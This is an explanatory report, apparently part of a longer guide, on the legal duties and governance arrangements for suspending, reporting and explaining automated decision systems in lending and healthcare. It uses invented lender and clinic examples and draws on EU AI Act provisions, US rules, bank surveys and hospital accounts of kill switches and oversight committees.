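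The invented lender could therefore decide every ordinary loan by software without asking for consent, but it would need staff for the applicants who object. The clinic would gain much less, because its decisions depend on health data. A decision counts as fully automated under the new rules if it has no "meaningful" human involvement, so a renewal that a doctor signs hurriedly might still count.

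US federal law gives refused borrowers no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Some states require a person to make certain health insurance decisions. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from using software to deny, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified clinician must make that decision, based on the patient's circumstances. Texas and Arizona have also restricted automated denials.

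These laws let software approve care but not refuse it, much as the invented lender's software stops refusing applicants when its fairness monitor finds a serious breach. This protects patients from wrong refusals by software, but not from a clinician who signs refusals without reading them. The laws bind insurers, which decide whether to pay for care, while medical licensing and malpractice law govern a hospital's decisions about whom to treat. Utah therefore had to set aside some of those rules before software could renew prescriptions.

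### Suspension

Article 26 of the AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to suspend. It applies when a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system, used according to its instructions, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable. From the dates above, the steps will be as follows:

1. The deployer suspends use of the system. Without undue delay, it informs the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises the market.
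2. If it identifies a serious incident, the deployer immediately informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
3. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 20 Corrective Actions and Duty of Information*. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, other deployers.

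The last step could spread a warning that would otherwise stay in one institution. Under the European rules, a hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts because it considered them a danger to patients would have to tell the vendor and an authority, and the vendor might have to tell every other hospital that used the model. The University of Michigan's hospital did not have to tell the vendor or an authority in 2020.

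Deployers that breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the online guide *Deployer Obligations Apply*. The Act sets no numerical limit for when a deployer must suspend a system. "Reason to consider" that a system "may" present a risk is a low standard, and an early statistical warning could meet it before anyone has found a cause. Under a strict reading, a lender would have to suspend its model at the first warning, even though investigating first would do less harm. A lender that has written down its two limits, and why the lower one leads only to a review, will be better placed to defend a decision to wait before suspending.

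When the invented lender's model misreads monthly incomes as annual, it is working as designed on the wrong data. That may breach the lender's separate duty to use relevant input data, but a lawyer could argue that the duty to suspend covers only use that follows the instructions, and that the lender was no longer following them. That would be an odd result, since the applicants are refused either way. The lender should suspend the model without waiting for that argument to be settled.

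Article 26 also does not specify a fallback, a partial suspension or the conditions for restarting. Article 14 comes closest by requiring a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". An insulin pump in a safe state must still deliver some insulin. A hospital model can stop safely and still leave patients in danger if nobody has arranged for staff to take over.

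Article 26 gives banks some relief but, as worded, only from the monitoring duty. The natural reading is that a bank must still suspend a dangerous credit model and report it.

In the United States, the OCC's November framework comes closest to describing a complete ethics switch for lending. It suggests that, before deploying a system, a bank record the circumstances that may require human review or suspension. For systems with serious consequences or much autonomy, the bank may also document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, keep operating and recover. A bank could use this as a checklist, but an examiner cannot fault the bank merely for leaving out an item.

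Similarly, the FDA can order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous device, but no general federal rule specifies when an American hospital must switch off a model that performs poorly on its patients. The UK's Consumer Duty does not mention suspending a model, but a lender that knowingly kept using one that led it to refuse people in error would struggle to show that it was acting to deliver good outcomes.

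### Reporting harm

Reporting rules are strongest for medical devices. When a US hospital learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death, it must report to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

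The reporting rules depend on someone connecting the injury with the software, which is unlikely when a sepsis model has failed to raise an alert. If the software is not legally a medical device, the hospital may have no federal duty to report the injury.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. Makers of medical devices in the EU already have similar deadlines for reporting injuries, so for those devices the new duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

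Unlawful discrimination by a credit model could be reportable as a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. The reporting deadline will be hard to apply because discrimination, unlike a death, may have no clear date. A lender may watch a selection ratio fall for months before it has enough evidence to call the gap discrimination. The EU AI Act's reporting article was not postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was postponed. Lenders are therefore unlikely to face the reporting requirement before December 2027.

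UK lenders have a broader and vaguer duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to be told. They would probably have to report a faulty model that had refused loans to thousands of people.

### Explaining a decision

A US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. These rules apply to every kind of model, so a lender cannot excuse a vague answer by saying its software is complex. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must also name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can check it for errors.

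The 30-day limit restricts how long a lender can run a suspension with too few staff. Suppose the invented lender receives 2,300 applications a week and its staff can decide 1,000, in order of arrival, so the queue grows by 1,300 a week. Someone who applies *t* weeks into the suspension waits 1.3*t* weeks, so anyone who applies after about 23 days will wait more than 30 days. Before then, the lender has to find more staff, bring in another fallback or stop taking applications.

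Giving applicants reasons for refusal can also help lenders detect errors. If a model has misread monthly incomes as annual, thousands of applicants will receive a letter citing low income, and some will know at once that it is wrong. A lender that counts complaints by the stated reason for refusal could spot the pattern within days of sending the letters.

In the EU, the GDPR gives people the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The company that ran the check had to explain which of her data it used and how, in terms she could understand, and a complex formula would not meet that requirement.

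Two other rights cover systems that leave the final decision to a person. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which set November 20, 2026 as its start date, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. Article 86 of the AI Act will let people ask a deployer what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected them. It covers the Act's listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A borrower who is refused credit will therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than a patient whose treatment followed a device's recommendation.

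An explanation of an automated decision helps only if the person can use it to find mistakes. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* describes an FCA study that tested different ways of explaining AI-assisted credit decisions to consumers. Explanations increased people's confidence. Listing the data the system had used made it harder for them to spot incorrect inputs but easier to challenge flawed reasoning. A lender worried about bad data might therefore do better to show an applicant one figure, such as an annual income of $4,000, and ask whether it is correct.

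## Who has the authority to stop a system, and the reasons not to use it

When the law requires an organization to suspend a dangerous system, a particular person has to do it, possibly at night or on a weekend. Duffus and May write that few banks can say who may stop a faulty AI system or who then answers to the regulator. They want a named individual to hold the power to stop a system, because accountability spread across a committee "tends to stall when speed matters most".

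### Assigning the authority

Hospitals often divide responsibility for an AI tool. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends a business owner, who knows the clinical work the tool affects, and a technology owner, who knows the tool itself. A hospital needs its own technology owner even for software it buys. A separate governance team, preferably including neither owner, oversees both and plans how to pause or retire the tool in an emergency.

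Either owner should be able to stop the tool without the other's approval, since one of them will sometimes be on leave. The invented lender and clinic could assign the powers as follows.

| Power | Lender | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one product or medicine for up to four hours | Any loan officer | Any doctor or pharmacist on duty |
| Suspend the whole system | Credit manager, or a deputy at night and on weekends | Medical director, or the doctor on call |
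| Hear of a suspension within an hour | Chief risk officer, complaints staff, vendor | Pharmacies, reception staff, vendor |
| Restart | Chief risk officer or a deputy, after someone outside the repair team has tested the fix | Medical director or a deputy, after the same test |

The deputy needs the owner's full authority to stop the system. If the deputy had to reach the credit manager first, an income fault that began on Friday evening could still continue until Monday.

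Nobody can be responsible for a system that is missing from the organization's records. Duffus and May say many banks lack a current list of where they use AI. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US bank regulator FDIC who now runs a company, says most of the unreported risk is in AI embedded in vendors' products (*The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*).

### Letting many people stop and few restart

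The people closest to a system often notice a fault first, as Michigan's nurses did with the sepsis alerts. Some have no time to ask permission to stop it. In an article by the American Medical Association, the physician Jesse Ehrenfeld imagines an operating room where an algorithm controls a patient's ventilator, and says he would need to know how to hit the "off" switch.

Suppose the lender has 20 loan officers, and each has a 10% chance of recognizing a real fault on a given day. If only one of them may stop the software, the chance of a stop that day is 10%. If any of them may, it is

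1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

The drawback is more needless stops. If each officer mistakenly stopped the software once every four years, the lender would have five needless stops a year, costing $150,000 at the earlier estimate of $30,000 per stop for the car loan model. Requiring two officers to agree would reduce needless stops to about one every 20 years, but the chance of catching a real fault on the first day would drop to 61%. Both figures assume that the officers judge independently, which is doubtful when they sit together and discuss the same odd files.

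The short pause in the table is a less disruptive compromise. At 14 applications an hour, a mistaken four-hour pause delays at most 56 applicants, and the credit manager has time to look at the evidence before deciding on anything larger.

Fewer people should be able to restart a system than to stop it, because pressure to restart grows with the queue, and whoever has to clear the queue is badly placed to judge the repair. But requiring one particular person's approval can also cause harm. In the earlier example of a faulty system that decides 1,000 cases a day, a suspension did less harm than the fault if it lasted one day and more if it lasted two. Waiting an extra day for one executive's signature could therefore make the suspension more harmful than the fault. That executive also has a personal reason to keep asking for more tests, since they would be blamed for a second failure. A restart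 procedure therefore needs a deputy who can approve the restart, a deadline for the decision, and a test that the software must pass.

### How common these arrangements are

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) does not show that most banks have no way to stop their AI, although American Banker's report on the survey is headlined *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). In April, the company asked 230 US banking professionals in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared". The widely repeated 72% combines the roughly 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators with the 34% who chose kill switch protocols. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for adversarial attacks.

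Bankers had to choose one of the four areas even if their institution was excellent in all of them, and if everyone had answered at random, the two leading answers would have totaled 50%. The survey shows where bankers feel their institutions are weakest, but it doesn't measure how many banks have a kill switch. The company's own press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), makes a similar mistake when it reports that 34% said the protocols "aren't in place". Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products, so an alarming figure helps its business.

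In the FT Longitude survey, 42% of banks had not defined a kill switch. Only 18% had complete, integrated AI governance (SAS, 2026). Unclear ownership may be as much of a problem as technology. Osborn (2026), in *Op Risk Benchmarking*, describes banks as still deciding who should be responsible for AI risk. Such a bank could have a working switch but no agreement on who controls it.

The available evidence from hospitals consists of individual accounts. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology leaders now design a tool's kill switch before the tool launches. *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) gives details from several of these leaders. UCHealth in Colorado has an "immediate kill switch" for the AI agents it uses in scheduling, billing and other administrative work. These agents cannot order treatment, so the switch covers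 the kind of work where a sudden stop is least likely to injure anyone. Yale New Haven Health lets administrative models act alone, with periodic audits, once they exceed set benchmarks, but requires a person in the loop for every tool that supports clinical decisions. An executive at Hoag, a California system that has not deployed agents, doubts that the oversight agents need is widely in place yet. None of these accounts describes a test of whether a switch works.

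Parkview Health has gone further in defining when to stop. Hasan Ahmad, a physician who helps run its information systems, described the approach on a health software company's podcast (SeamlessMD's *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*). Before an AI tool goes live, he wants to know who owns it and what numbers would count as success and failure. Parkview already applies similar rules to ordinary alerts in its patient records. Staff check each new alert after 30 and 60 days and retire it if it still isn't working by day 90. A single committee that includes clinicians has explicit authority to retire alerts.

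One of Parkview's alerts had fired 94,000 times in six months, or roughly 500 times a day, and clinicians acted on 1% of those alerts. The overhaul removed about a quarter of the alerts that interrupt clinicians, and Ahmad reports that "nothing bad happened". The result is encouraging, but clinicians had mostly ignored these alerts, and retiring a tool they rely on would be a harder test.

### Why people leave a faulty system running

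Ahmad says the old alerts stay on because nobody gets into trouble over an alert that fires too often, while people imagine the worst that could happen if it were turned off. Sometimes the person who requested the alert has left and nobody else feels entitled to remove it. With AI tools, a signed contract, an enthusiastic sponsor and the money already spent add to the resistance to turning them off.

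The lender's accounting also discourages the credit manager from suspending the car loan model. The $30,000 cost of a suspension appears in that month's results under the manager's name, but the profit lost when the model wrongly refuses reliable borrowers isn't recorded. If the manager's bonus depends on loan volume, it adds a financial reason to delay. The lender could adjust the bonus so that managers don't lose money for a suspension that followed the written conditions.

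A likely backlog is a better reason to hesitate before stopping a system. Meghji points out that switching off AI in the middle of payments or debt collection, without a fallback, is itself an operational incident. He recommends that a bank first slow the system, then restrict it, then add human review, and only then stop it completely. These steps make it easier to start intervening, but a nervous manager could stay at one of them indefinitely. A deadline for each step would help. For example, a model still outside its limits after two days of human review would be switched off automatically.

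Managers may also fear suspending a system because doing so implies that some earlier decisions were wrong, which invites complaints and claims for compensation. European organizations will also have to report some suspensions to an authority, which could deter them, although leaving a dangerous system running would be the more serious breach. A lender can reduce managers' fear by recording an early stop as a precaution and judging the manager on the evidence available at the time, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

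People can act on all these motives more easily when the evidence is doubtful. Meghji thinks most institutions that deploy AI have not defined abnormal behavior, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done. That is one former official's impression, but Ahmad sees the same thing in hospitals, where a tool with no definition of failure "just didn't succeed yet" and can linger for years. A written limit lets the manager carry out an agreed rule without accusing a colleague of building a bad model.

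A bank that relies on a vendor's system may not have the power to suspend it. Duffus and May warn that the system's named owner at the bank has no real authority unless the contract grants it, and that older software agreements usually do not. They advise banks to require vendors to report incidents and model changes promptly, provide information about the model and its data, and pass on complaints that point to a fault. The lender should also check what it owes during a suspension. If it must pay the vendor a minimum monthly fee while also paying staff to decide by hand, it has a financial reason not to stop the system.

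Refusing a tool at the start is easier than stopping it later. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee that has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*. No patient depended on those tools yet, and no staff had to take over their work. CommonSpirit also dropped an AI note-taking vendor that could not meet its terms on patient data, but it did so while renegotiating the contract, when leaving was simplest.

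### Stopping for the wrong reasons

Organizations also switch off AI for reasons unrelated to harm. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists tools that health systems dropped because patients ignored them or because Epic, their records supplier, had made them redundant. Those are sound business reasons, but the danger is that an organization presents a convenient stop as an ethical one. For example, a lender that wants fewer loans on its books before the end of the quarter could suspend its model "as a precaution" and leave applicants waiting in a queue instead of refusing them.

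Public pressure can also lead to a stop that is too broad. After a newspaper story about one injured patient, the clinic might suspend every automated renewal even though the fault affects only one medicine, which would harm people who need other medicines. CommonSpirit tries to counter such reactions on its AI dashboard, which lists its 260 active AI tools beside a figure for last year's deaths in the parking lots and garages of North American hospitals, 120. Its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, wants leaders to remember that risk is everywhere and that ignoring AI's potential is also a failure. The comparison doesn't show how many patients AI has harmed, but a decision to stop a system still needs to be justified.

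A log of every suspension, including the evidence for it and the name of whoever ordered it, makes abuse easier to detect. Suppose a lender suspended its models 12 times in three years, 11 times after a rise in approvals and once after a rise in refusals. If both kinds of fault were equally common and the lender treated them alike, the chance that 11 or more of the 12 suspensions would follow a rise in approvals would be 13/4,096, or about 0.3%. The lender may have an innocent explanation, such as a run of fraud, but its board should ask for one.

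### Data monitoring committees

Clinical trials face similar conflicts of interest. The researchers want to finish, the sponsor has paid for the trial, and stopping too early may leave the medical question unanswered. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, usually made up of independent clinicians and at least one statistician. The committee sees interim results for each treatment group. The researchers generally do not, because a doctor who knew one treatment was ahead might treat patients differently. A charter written in advance sets how strong the evidence should be before the committee considers stopping for harm, for clear benefit or because the trial is unlikely to find anything. The committee then recommends whether to stop, and the sponsor decides.

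In 2002, for example, a US trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women, part of the Women's Health Initiative, stopped about three years early on its committee's recommendation. The breast cancer results had crossed a limit set in advance, and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

Independent reviewers would also work well at a hospital or a lender. A statistician from another hospital can judge a sepsis model that they had no part in choosing or buying. A lender would have to pay outside reviewers and show them its trade secrets, so it should appoint them for a single fixed term. They would then not be tempted to please managers in the hope of being reappointed.

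Keeping results confidential would be less useful for a working model than for a trial. A trial committee compares groups that the researchers formed at random, but a working model usually has no such comparison group, so a committee monitoring it would see the same ambiguous records as everyone else. Secrecy would also keep figures from the staff who have to repair the fault. The lender might still hide its running selection ratio from the marketing team, which could otherwise manipulate it.

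Stopping rules agreed in advance suit both sectors, but the committee would be too slow to apply them. If it met every three months, the lender would decide 30,000 applications between meetings. The committee would be more useful setting the limits, examining warnings that managers have explained away, and approving a restart after a serious fault.

The committee's advisory role is the hardest part to copy. A trial sponsor that rejects its committee's advice has to deal with regulators and ethics boards, but a lender's managers could set the advice aside, as Utah did when it kept its prescription-renewal trial running after members of the medical licensing board asked for a halt. An organization that wants its committee to have more influence could have a recommendation to suspend take effect after 24 hours unless a named executive refuses in writing and sends the reasons to the board of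 directors.

### Auditors, shared reports and the public

An audit can check whether these arrangements exist in practice. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behavior is consistent with relevant principles or norms. It distinguishes functionality audits, which examine the reasons behind decisions, from code audits, which review the program, and impact audits, which study its effects. A code audit of the lender's model would find nothing wrong, because the income fault is in the data, but an impact audit could find the people the model refused.

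Auditors need to be independent of the people they audit, but their findings are not instructions to managers. An organization may also write the principles it is audited against. Mökander and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", in which an organization picks principles that justify what it already does. A lender with weak fairness limits could pass an audit against them every year. An annual audit is too slow to trigger a stop and is better suited to checking that the suspension log is complete and that the deputy's password works.

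Shared incident reports could reveal faults that are too rare for one hospital to recognize. Suppose a model injures one patient in 50,000, and 25 hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients a year. On average, each hospital would see one case every five years, while the group would see five a year. KidsX, a consortium of more than 25 pediatric health systems, may be a suitable network for sharing these reports. Its leader, an executive at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, suggests using it to share experience with AI agents.

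Shared reports help only if staff connect the injury with the software. Joyce and colleagues say this can be harder when frequent updates change a tool's risks. If staff recognized the software's part in only one case out of five, the 25 hospitals would produce one report a year between them. Some health systems now send every safety report that might involve AI to a specialist, who should identify more of these cases. Lenders have less reason to take part because reporting a fault may reveal it to competitors and rejected applicants' lawyers. Reporting would be safer for them if an independent body removed their names.

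Patients and borrowers bear most of the harm, but many never learn that software was involved. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families have traditionally been among the first to detect harm, but that the tools hospitals use are largely invisible to them. People can therefore have a say only if they are told when software has played a part.

They could contribute most when an organization sets its limits. Deciding how many delayed renewals to accept to prevent one injury is a value judgment, and statisticians have no special authority to make it. The clinic could put the question to a panel that includes patients on blood thinners and patients who have run out of tablets over a weekend. Refused loan applicants are harder to recruit because they are not customers, but debt advice charities could speak for some of them.

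Letting patients and loan applicants stop the software would go too far, since a few angry patients could interrupt everyone else's treatment. A right to a prompt answer would be safer. For example, if ten people complained within a month about the same reason for refusing a loan, the lender's credit manager would have two working days to pause those refusals or publish the reasons for continuing them. Organized groups can already press for something similar, as the Student Borrower Protection Center did with Upstart.
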